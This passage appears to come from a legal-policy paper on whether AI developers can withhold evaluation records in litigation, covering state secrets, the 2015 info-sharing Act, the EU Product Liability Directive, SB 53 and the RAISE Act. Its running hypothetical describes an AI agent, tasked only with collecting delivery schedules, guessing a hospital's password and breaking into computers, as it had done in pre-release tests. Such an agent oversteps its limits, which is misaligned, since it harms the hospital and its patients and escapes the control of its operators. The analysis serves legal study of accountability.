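Air accident law also lets judges review withheld evidence privately, which *Reynolds* does not guarantee. Congress gave cockpit recordings unusual protection, and litigants generally can't get those that the National Transportation Safety Board has not made public. But a judge can listen to a recording privately and release part of it if the public material is not enough for a fair trial.

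Ten years after the Waycross families lost, the D.C. Circuit drew a similar line for military crashes in *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). The survivor of an Air Force crash was suing a propeller maker and wanted the Air Force's investigation report. The court protected statements that witnesses had made under a promise of confidentiality, but not the mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. Under that approach, the Waycross widows might have received much of the accident report if the Air Force had been worried only about whether witnesses would speak honestly.

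A law that stops the government from releasing a report may also not stop a plaintiff from getting it. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, killing 49 people, the airline tried to withhold safety reports that its employees had filed voluntarily, citing a law that restricts the Federal Aviation Administration's disclosure of such information. In 2008, a federal judge ruled that the law applied only to the agency and refused to create a privilege for the reports. A developer that relies on the 2015 Act would have much the same problem.

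### Reports to GOLD EAGLE

GOLD EAGLE is a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House launched it on July 14, 2026, under the same executive order that created the classified benchmark. It coordinates the search for vulnerabilities and the release of patches, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The Treasury, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

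The clearinghouse apparently depends on the 2015 Act to reassure companies that share information. Protect Democracy quotes an official as saying the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act were not renewed.

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until December 11. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, it lapsed for about six weeks, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. The latest extension came in a temporary funding bill, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). KTRH's *Thune* (2026) reported that on December 4 the Senate majority leader was still warning that Congress needed a funding deal by the weekend.

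Starks (2026) reported in November, in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, that the House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year renewal of the Act but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants Congress to add limits on government pressure over online speech before renewing it. If the Act expires, it will still protect information that companies shared under it before then.

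The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of security weaknesses and of ways to defeat security controls, along with defensive measures. Its text, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, gives several protections to indicators that a company shares with the federal government:

- sharing them does not waive any privilege or trade secret protection;
- the government must withhold them from people who make public-records requests;
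- agencies may use them only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity and prosecuting computer crime, and mostly may not use them to regulate the company's lawful activities.

The Act also bars lawsuits over the sharing itself. If the developer told GOLD EAGLE how its agent had got past the hospital's password, the hospital could not sue the developer for sharing that information, but it could still sue over the break-in.

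To keep this liability protection, companies generally have to send electronic reports through a process at the Department of Homeland Security. The president may designate a second channel, but only at an agency outside the Defense Department. This may matter for GOLD EAGLE, because a developer that sent its report straight to the NSA might lose the protection.

None of this gives the developer a privilege against the hospital's discovery requests. The developer's best argument comes from a clause that exempts shared indicators from any state "provision of law requiring disclosure of information or records". Read literally, that could include a state court's discovery rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) also mentions protection from disclosure "in court proceedings" but doesn't explain it.

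But the clause appears beside the federal public-records law, and it requires the government to withhold the information "from the public", not from litigants. A parallel clause about information shared with state governments lists freedom of information, open meetings and similar laws, but does not mention discovery. In the 2022 Act on cyber incidents, Congress stated explicitly that the reports are not subject to discovery. It would be odd for the 2015 Act to bar discovery without mentioning it.

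Much of what the hospital wants would not be an indicator anyway. A description of the weak password probably qualifies, but the number of test runs in which the agent broke into other computers, the engineer's proposed fix and the manager's reply concern the developer's product and decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but Congress should update them. Even broader definitions would not clearly cover a manager's reasons for refusing a fix.

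### Whether protection makes reports more honest

The argument for these laws is that a company afraid of being sued writes less down and tells fewer people. An engineer who expects a jury to read her blunt message about an agent may make the point by phone instead, which leaves no record for others to learn from, including developers whose own agents may have the same fault. Starks reports that thirty-five business groups made a version of this argument to Congress in November. They wrote that AI lets attackers exploit weaknesses at machine speed, so defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly.

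Aviation provides the best evidence for this view. NASA has collected more than two million confidential safety reports since 1976, mostly from pilots and others who had no duty to file them. The main incentives to report are that NASA removes names and that regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations. This is good evidence that people report more when they don't expect punishment, but weaker evidence that a company would be more honest if injured people could not obtain its records.

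The record of the 2015 Act is weaker. The law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* reports that sharing with the Department of Homeland Security fell to "an all-time low" while the Act was in force. It attributes this partly to the narrow range of information the Act covers and how little companies got back from the government. It also mentions continuing fears of liability, so supporters can argue that the protection was too weak.

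The Act's lapse in 2025 was a poor test of its importance because it lasted only six weeks and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting.

Reports are also missing because people fail to recognize or find problems, not only because they are afraid. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital incident systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients, often because staff had not recognized the harm as something to report. Many states already protected hospitals' internal reviews at the time. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models also missed one, and a privilege would not have helped find it.

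Openness has not always led to more lawsuits either. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that a company must hide its mistakes to survive them.

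Lawsuits can reveal problems that internal reporting misses. In a 2013 study, the law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed and interviewed hospital risk managers and found that many used malpractice claims to learn about errors their staff had not reported. Similarly, an AI developer may not know that its agent damaged scanners until the hospital complains.

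## What AI liability and transparency laws say about withheld evidence

Courts and legislatures wrote most of the rules on secret evidence before anyone had sued over an AI model. Newer laws on AI and software can change the consequences of withholding evaluation records. In the European Union, a developer that withholds evidence will soon risk having a court presume that its product was defective. The US laws in force mostly concern what developers publish, and developers face few consequences for leaving something out.

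### The EU's presumption of a defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects even if they were careful. It applies to products first put on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but the EU corrected it in May.

Even if the hospital were in Europe, it could not use the Directive to recover the cost of its scanners, because only individuals can claim and the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. But if the hospital were in Munich and a patient were harmed because no scanner was working, she could sue the developer, since the Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm.

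Article 9 would give her access to the developer's evidence if she first presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The hospital's network logs and the developer's published safety report might be enough. This requirement is stricter in one way than the first stage of a US lawsuit, where a plaintiff can usually rely on allegations that the judge assumes to be true.

The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. To decide what is proportionate, the court considers the legitimate interests of both sides and of third parties, especially in trade secrets and other confidential information. If it orders disclosure of a trade secret, it can take measures to keep the secret confidential during and after the case.

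The recitals (introductory notes) in the Directive text published by the Council of the EU give examples of these measures. A court can limit who may read a document, limit who may attend a hearing, or give the other side a redacted version. The first two resemble a US protective order. A redacted version could omit the passage the patient needs, although the judge must consider her right to a fair trial.

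Under the recitals, a defendant may have to compile its existing evidence into new documents and disclose them. The patient could therefore ask for a list of every pre-release run in which the agent left its task, with the settings for each. In the US, a party generally has to hand over existing documents but doesn't have to create new ones for its opponent.

Some of the five records would still be hard to get. Courts should protect communications with lawyers under EU and national law, so access to the lawyers' incident review could vary by country. Whether a court can demand evidence from outsiders, such as the evaluator, also depends on national law. The developer has a copy of the evaluator's report at its disposal. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive also lets a victim sue the importer, but the importer may never have received the report. The patient should still sue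 the developer, because it has the records.

### What happens if the developer refuses

Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9. The court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if defectiveness is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The patient would still have to prove her injury.

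US judges can impose a similar penalty for defying a discovery order, as the trial judge did in *Reynolds* when he treated the Air Force's negligence as proved. But they choose among several penalties, while the EU presumption is automatic. The developer can rebut the presumption, but would struggle to show that the agent was safe without producing the test records it had refused to disclose.

The effect of partial disclosure is less clear. A developer has complied if the judge approved its redactions, but not if it handed over a one-page summary when the judge had ordered the transcripts. Many cases will fall between these, such as a developer that searches its logs honestly but misses a relevant transcript. The recitals explain the presumption as an incentive to comply, which is a reason not to apply it to an honest mistake, but Article 10 has no explicit exception for one.

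Even if the developer discloses everything, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both when the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. She does not have to explain the AI system's particular characteristics or how they make her case difficult. The presumption matters because 200 transcripts of an agent's behavior may not show why it guessed a password.

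A developer may also be worse off in court if its AI system never kept logs that the law requires. The court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the recitals give a failure to build in legally required logging as an example.

What the developer knew matters less than in a US negligence suit. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, a standard that doesn't depend on what the particular company knew. The manager's email about delaying the launch would therefore add little. The pre-release test would be very damaging, because a developer cannot easily argue that a defect was undiscoverable after finding it in 3% of its own trial runs.

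### Secrets the Directive does not mention

Neither Article 9 nor Article 10 mentions national security. A judge could treat a classified benchmark score as "confidential information" and refuse to order its disclosure. The developer would then have disclosed everything the judge required, and the court would have no reason to presume a defect. The EU treaties also leave national security to each member state, so a European government could try to protect its own secrets under national law.

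A US secret is a harder case. If the Munich court ordered the developer to disclose the score and the US government forbade it, then on a literal reading the developer would have failed to disclose relevant evidence, and the court would have to presume a defect. The developer could reasonably argue that evidence it cannot legally hand over is not at its disposal. But if that argument succeeded, any foreign government could block the presumption for its own companies by forbidding disclosure. In the US, the jury must not draw an adverse inference when the government claims the state secrets privilege. A US developer could therefore benefit at home from secrecy that counts against it in Europe.

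It may take years for courts to settle these questions. Each member state must first put the Directive into its own law, by December 9, 2026. By June, about a third of the states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's cabinet approved one in December 2025. States may not make the rules stricter or weaker unless the Directive allows it, so at first they will differ mainly in timing. If a state is late, a victim generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law to fit it as far as possible.

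Models already on sale by December 8 stay under the 1985 directive, which has no rule on disclosing evidence. That directive will cover much of the AI in use for a while. But under the new directive's recitals, a substantially modified product counts as newly marketed, even if the modification is a software update, so retraining an old agent may bring it under the new rules.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped the hospital itself, because businesses as well as individuals could have used it to bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the victim sued. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Judges would also have had to consider confidential information related to national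 security, which the product law does not mention. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Even if the directive had passed, its disclosure rules might not have helped the hospital, since an agent that collects delivery schedules is probably not a high-risk system.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal statute equivalent to Article 10. The closest proposal on liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous products. As introduced, it does not seem to contain special rules on discovery, trade secrets or state secrets.

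It could still change how courts handle trade secrets, because judges would generally apply federal privilege law to a federal claim instead of a state's trade secret privilege. The hospital would still have to explain why it needs the pre-release test, but the developer would also have to show how disclosure would hurt it.

The government's privilege would be unaffected, because after *Fazaga* a statute that does not mention the state secrets privilege leaves it in place.

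The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer AI developers immunity in return for disclosure. The immunity would cover errors that an AI product makes when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the main instructions that govern the model's behavior and a model card describing its testing and known weaknesses. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify the redactions in writing. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

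Under this bill, a developer that hides a safety problem could lose its immunity, which could hurt it much more than a fine, but only if someone discovers the omission. A patient who suspects that a model card left out a dangerous failure can check only by comparing it with the internal test results. The bill does not appear to specify whether discovery comes before the ruling on immunity. If it does, the developer's evaluation records could be exposed, but if the judge rules first, the patient may lose because of a misleading model card. The bill also seems to leave the rules on state secrets unchanged. It would not cover the hospital's suit, because the logistics firm was not using the agent to provide a professional service.

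A federal law that overrides state law could matter more than any rule about evidence, because a plaintiff without a valid claim gets no discovery. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a legislative proposal to override them. Its targets included state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order could not cancel state laws by itself. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws and stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models.

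That last recommendation would fit a suit over a shooter's use of a chatbot better than it fits the hospital's suit, in which the customer only wanted delivery schedules and nobody told the agent to break in. A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, also published in March, combined federal preemption with product liability claims much like those in the AI LEAD Act. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill this Congress does not pass will lapse in January.

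### What California and New York let developers redact

State transparency laws have made more progress. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. These requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

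These developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* lists the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year retention period. Large developers will also have to send the state's financial regulator summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from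 their internal use of models.

Under California's law, the developer first decides what to redact and does not have to show an official the full text beforehand. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a published document breaks the rules. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The attorney general may struggle to spot an unjustified redaction because the public explanation can be vague.

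Omitting something from a safety report is easier than redacting it. SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer can write a short one that never mentions the six break-ins. The five-year rule covers only redacted information, so it would not require the developer to keep the transcripts. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. An agent that breaks into a few computers also may not pose a catastrophic risk under the law's definition, which requires a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

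Incident reports have similar limits. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office. New York will give it 72 hours after it determines that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In California, a loss of control that injured a patient would count, but broken scanners alone would not. The reporting form covers only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

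### Why a redaction is not a privilege

The text of SB 53 gives little support for the argument that a developer may withhold a passage from the hospital in court because the state lets it withhold that passage from the public. The permission to redact applies when a developer publishes documents to comply with the law, and handing a document to an opponent under a court order is not publication. The law's duties also "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and discovery is an existing right. California judges have no power to turn the permission into a new privilege.

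The same reasoning applies to incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act, so a reporter can't use that act to get them from the Office of Emergency Services. The hospital would instead ask the developer for its copy of the report and its records of the investigation behind it.

The duty to keep the unredacted text helps a plaintiff. A redaction notice shows that a fuller version exists, roughly what the missing passage concerns and why the developer cut it. The hospital can use the notice to write a precise discovery request. A developer that had deleted the passage within five years would have to explain to the judge why it broke state law. If the developer redacted the passage as a trade secret, it can make the same claim in court, but there it needs evidence and has to explain why a protective order is not enough.

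If the developer redacted a passage for national security, it can't claim the state secrets privilege over that passage, even if its concern is reasonable. It can ask for a strict protective order, or tell the government and hope it intervenes. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a testing agreement prohibited any mention of a benchmark score, the developer might not have to include the score in its safety report, but the agreement still could not block a discovery request.

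### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

A lawsuit by xAI over another California law, AB 2013, could weaken these publication rules. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contained copyrighted material or personal information, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law exempts some security, aviation and defense systems but has no exception for trade secrets.

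xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

xAI's trade secret argument is the weaker of its first two. Since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984, the Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property the government may not take without paying. Courts usually weigh the economic damage, the purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it developed the information. As Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a valuable method of filtering. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without suing, and xAI has also published one. xAI's best point is that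 the law covers models released since January 2022, so a company cannot avoid disclosure by leaving the California market now.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but xAI had to show that a win was likely. He objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

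The First Amendment argument is the bigger threat to safety laws. Courts are usually lenient when a state makes companies disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI wants to limit this leniency to rules that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. If the judges agreed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be challenged on the same grounds. Their redaction clauses would be little help, because a company allowed to redact its trade secrets could still object to being forced to speak at all.

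Bernal applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to have a substantial interest and a rule suited to that interest. Even this test would give companies a stronger basis for suing, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief on California's side, told Transformer he expected the courts to lean toward the state but worried that repeated requests for injunctions could make disclosure rules stop and start unpredictably.

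The Ninth Circuit recently let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges draw a similar line for AI, a rule requiring developers to publish measured test results may be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring them to assess the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 requires summaries of both test results and risk assessments.

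A victory for xAI would not let developers withhold evaluation records in discovery. Courts routinely compel witnesses and companies to give evidence, and a trade secret keeps its value if only the hospital's lawyers read it. But a victory would hurt plaintiffs earlier in a lawsuit if it let developers stop publishing safety reports. Those reports are among the few sources the hospital has when it writes its complaint, and the Munich patient needs similar material to make her claim plausible. Without them, more suits would fail before any judge considered a secrecy claim.

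### The laws side by side

Only the EU law has its own penalty for withholding evidence from a court.

| Law or bill | Who may withhold | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defendant, if the court limits disclosure to protect confidential information | The judge | A presumed defect if the defendant fails to make a required disclosure |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Anyone with an ordinary privilege | The judge | Ordinary discovery penalties |
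| RISE Act (bill) | A developer, for trade secrets unrelated to safety | The judge, if a plaintiff disputes the immunity | Loss of immunity if the developer left out required information |
| SB 53 | A developer, in its published documents, for any of the five permitted reasons | The attorney general, after publication | Up to $1 million per violation; no privilege in court |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A developer, on the same grounds as in SB 53 | State officials | A civil penalty for violations; no privilege in court |
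| AB 2013 | Nobody, though developers choose how much detail to give | State officials, probably under unfair competition law | A possible enforcement suit; no privilege in court |

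## Whether AI developers should get the deference the government gets

No US law on AI specifies how far a judge should trust a developer that swears a record is too dangerous to hand over. When the government makes such a claim, judges generally accept an official's reasonable prediction of harm, and many courts say they owe that prediction "utmost deference". A developer has no right to this treatment, but it can ask for something similar by filing a sworn statement about malicious hackers and urging the judge to accept it without further inquiry. Judges should refuse, because most of the reasons for deferring to the government do not apply to a company defending itself against a claim for damages. Some of the developer's fears may still be justified, and courts can address them without deferring to the developer.

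### Reasons to trust the developer

Few people openly argue that AI companies deserve as much deference as the Pentagon gets, so anyone making that case has to borrow arguments from other debates.

Some evaluation records are dangerous to disclose, as Anthropic argues in explaining why it redacts them. Suppose the agent in the hospital's case broke into other computers during the pre-release test through a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The transcripts would then show others how to do the same. Records of a test on biological weapons could be worse, because the human body can't be patched the way software can.

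Rival developers and foreign intelligence services would also like to read these records, and a hospital's law firm is probably easier to hack than an AI company. A judge can punish a lawyer who violates a protective order, but that does not stop a hacker or undo a disclosure.

Judges may also be bad at predicting which details would be harmful to disclose. Eight Republican senators made this argument about government secrets in their minority views in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *State Secrets Protection Act* (2008), a report on a bill to reform the state secrets privilege. They wrote that a department head's expertise, intelligence and staff "dwarf" those of a trial judge. A developer could say much the same about its security team, which knows far better than a judge how an outsider could misuse ten lines of a transcript.

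Fear of lawsuits may discourage candid testing too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to describe dangers in writing. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the Ford Pinto case, in which Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture and its managers had gone ahead without inexpensive fixes. A developer's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to run the test, or at least not to write about it.

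### Why a company has a weaker claim

The fullest defense of deference to the government is *The SSPA* (Grossman 2009), testimony to Congress by an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Grossman argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for military and diplomatic secrets, and that judges have neither the authority nor the expertise to second-guess the president's decisions about them. He quoted a 1948 opinion in which the Supreme Court said such decisions belong to officials "directly responsible to the people whose welfare they advance or imperil".

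The constitutional argument for deference does not help a developer, because a judge who orders a company to produce its safety tests is not taking power from another branch of government. The argument from political accountability does not apply either, because voters can at least in theory punish a president who abuses secrecy but cannot remove an AI company's chief executive. The government's secrecy claim must also come from a department head who has personally considered it, while a developer's claim might come from the lawyers it pays to defeat the lawsuit.

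The developer's best argument for deference is expertise, but that is a reason to listen to the company's engineers, not to defer to them. Drug companies know more chemistry than judges, so courts hear their scientists as witnesses and let the other side question them. Government officials may also rely on intelligence reports that no outside expert has seen, but an independent security researcher can read a transcript and assess whether it contains a working attack.

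Even the government's advantage in expertise has limits. William Webster, a former federal judge who had also led the FBI and the CIA, said in a statement in the Congressional Record (2008) that judges are "fully competent" to review secrecy claims independently.

A developer also has a motive to exaggerate the need for secrecy. In *National Security Issues in Civil Litigation*, the lawyers Florence and Gerke (2008) warn that the government usually has an interest in the cases where it claims the privilege, and may be tempted to use it to avoid liability or embarrassment. They cite the declassified *Reynolds* accident report as an example. A developer being sued always has such an interest, because it may have to pay if the evidence comes out.

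### When the defendant controls the proof

Liability should make companies prevent harm when prevention is cheaper than the damage. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and would prevent $10 million of damage to hospitals. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage will buy the safeguard. If the hospitals can prove only one case in four because the developer holds the evidence, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million and saves $1.5 million by leaving the safeguard out. It might still buy the safeguard to avoid bad publicity.

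In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out that a plaintiff has to explain why it needs a record, but often can't do so without having seen it. They call the result the "privatization of proof", where one side can demand a justification for access while withholding the information needed to give one. The families in the tire cases had a similar problem when they tried to show why they needed the rubber recipes.

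Cen and colleagues' most striking evidence concerns TrueAllele, commercial software that helps prosecutors decide whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. They found 24 proceedings in which the two sides fought over access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of the 21, a California court reasoned in 2015 that the defense could rely on published descriptions of the method and on validation studies.

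A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in 2021. It noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies. It also had evidence about a similar program, whose source code another court had ordered disclosed. An audit had found that this program left out some of the DNA data, which could make a suspect look guiltier. Nobody could have learned of the omission from the program's documentation.

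These were mostly criminal cases about source code, which is more like a tire's formula than its test results, so they don't show how often a civil court would let a developer withhold safety tests. But judges in these cases sometimes accepted a company's own account of its product, even when someone could go to prison because of it.

The worry about candid testing is more serious because companies can avoid creating evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recommends requiring developers to document dangers and opening the documents to outside scrutiny. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that good records protect a developer by showing that it took reasonable care, which is true if the developer acted on what it found. The emails in the hospital's case hurt the developer only because the manager refused the engineer's fix, and they would have helped if the manager had approved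 it. Secrecy would therefore help careless developers more than careful ones.

A developer might still run fewer voluntary tests. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to do so without hiding the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safe harbors that would protect researchers and auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions, but only when they test a model in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. A hospital could still use the testers' findings.

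### Dangerous detail and evidence of fault

Both sides' arguments become easier to judge if the court asks what the hospital has to prove and which details it needs for that.

| What the hospital must prove | Evidence a court can usually release to its lawyers | Detail a court may need to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had failed before launch | The date, the model version, the safeguards in use, and the 6 failures in 200 runs | The commands that broke into each computer |
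| The developer knew | The names of those who read the results, and their replies | Usually nothing |
| A fix was available | The proposed change, its cost, and test results with and without it | Ways to get around the fix |
| The same fault damaged the scanners | An expert's comparison of the test with the incident | The full transcripts |

A jury can decide whether a manager ignored a warning without learning how to break into a computer. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases made a similar distinction when she allowed redactions for weapons advice but not for ChatGPT's other responses. So a developer should not be allowed to withhold an entire test because some of it is dangerous.

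Causation is harder because the developer may argue that the agent used one method in the test and a different one at the hospital, and an expert would have to read both sets of commands to check. The same problem would arise if someone used a chatbot to make a weapon and a victim's family sued. The jury would need to know whether the chatbot's answer contained a step that made the weapon work, but only an expert would need to see the step. The danger is a reason to limit who reads the record, but it doesn't justify leaving causation undecided.

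Cen and colleagues also point out that if a developer has good reason to protect its source code, the court can instead order it to provide internal test results, more detailed documentation or supervised testing. They suggest that the legal claim should set the baseline for how much access a plaintiff gets, so that a developer can't offer whichever substitute reveals least. A summary of how the hospital's agent works may be enough to explain the product to a jury, but it will not show what the developer knew at launch.

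### Making the judge look

The simplest check is to require the judge to read the disputed evidence privately, or "in camera". Judges already do this with lawyers' messages and some government records, but they can usually choose whether to. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited research finding that courts had required in camera inspection in fewer than a third of the reported state secrets cases. The ACLU (2009), a civil liberties group, quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who asked why every subordinate in a department could see a secret but the judge could not.

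Permitting judges to inspect withheld evidence may not be enough to ensure that they check secrecy claims. In freedom of information cases, judges can already read the records, yet Perlin's *Defense and Deference* (2020) found that courts accepted inadequate government explanations for withholding classified records 76.2% of the time. The quality of the explanation made no statistically significant difference to who won. The study did not cover the state secrets privilege, but it suggests that many judges will not look closely unless the law requires them to.

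Compulsory review would help most with a short document, such as the page of the evaluator's report that mentions the benchmark score. It would help less with thousands of transcripts, because a judge reading a sample might miss a rare failure or not recognize one. The hospital's lawyers could not point it out, because they would be excluded from the review.

### An expert for the court

A judge who does not understand the evidence can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the judge in *Hepting v. AT&T* considered doing. A judge can also appoint a special master, an outsider who does part of the court's work, such as sorting through a large set of documents.

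Perlin describes a case in which using a special master worked. In 1981, The Washington Post asked the Defense Department for records on the failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute eventually covered 2,000 documents totaling 14,000 pages. Seven years into the lawsuit, a special master reviewed a sample and questioned some of the secrecy claims. The department reconsidered and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press report that it had not identified to the court as a news story.

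An AI expert could similarly tell a judge which lines of a transcript describe a working attack and which merely embarrass the developer. Using such an expert is probably the best response to the argument that judges lack expertise, at least when no government secret is involved. Finding someone independent is difficult because many of the people who understand these tests have ties to a developer or need its permission to test its models. The judge should require candidates to disclose those ties and let both sides object. Courts can divide the cost of the expert between the parties, and it would be reasonable for the developer to pay most of it if its secrecy claim made the expert necessary.

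For classified evidence, the expert would need a security clearance, which the government controls. Florence and Gerke recommend that courts have access to experts who already have one. Otherwise, the government could delay the review of its own claim by taking months to clear the expert.

### Lawyers with security clearances

Cleared counsel are lawyers with security clearances who are allowed to see classified evidence on a client's behalf but not to tell the client about it. They have represented Guantánamo detainees and defendants in criminal cases. They have an advantage over a judge reading alone because they know what their client has to prove. The hospital's lawyer might notice that the developer received the benchmark score two weeks before the manager refused the engineer's fix, even if a judge saw nothing important about the date.

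Being unable to consult the client would hinder the hospital's lawyer less than it hinders many plaintiffs' lawyers. A man who says the CIA tortured him may be the only person who can spot a false statement in a secret file about his detention, but the hospital's executives know nothing about the classified benchmark. The hospital's AI expert might know something about it, so the expert would need a clearance too.

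Courts are reluctant to use cleared counsel in state secrets cases, as the ruling in *Restis* showed. They have some reason to worry about leaks, which occurred in the A-12 litigation.

Florence and Gerke suggest letting the court choose from a list of lawyers who already have clearances. That would avoid a long wait and make it harder for the government to reject a lawyer it dislikes, but the hospital might end up with an espionage expert who knows very little about AI. The developer's own secrets don't require this process, because a protective order can let the hospital's chosen lawyers read the record without government clearance.

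### Unclassified substitutes

The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980 governs the use of classified evidence in federal criminal cases. Congress passed it mainly because defendants, often former officials, were threatening to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges. Under CIPA, the judge first decides, in a closed hearing, whether the classified evidence is relevant and admissible. The government can then offer in its place a summary, a redacted document or a statement admitting the facts the evidence would prove. The judge accepts the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defense.

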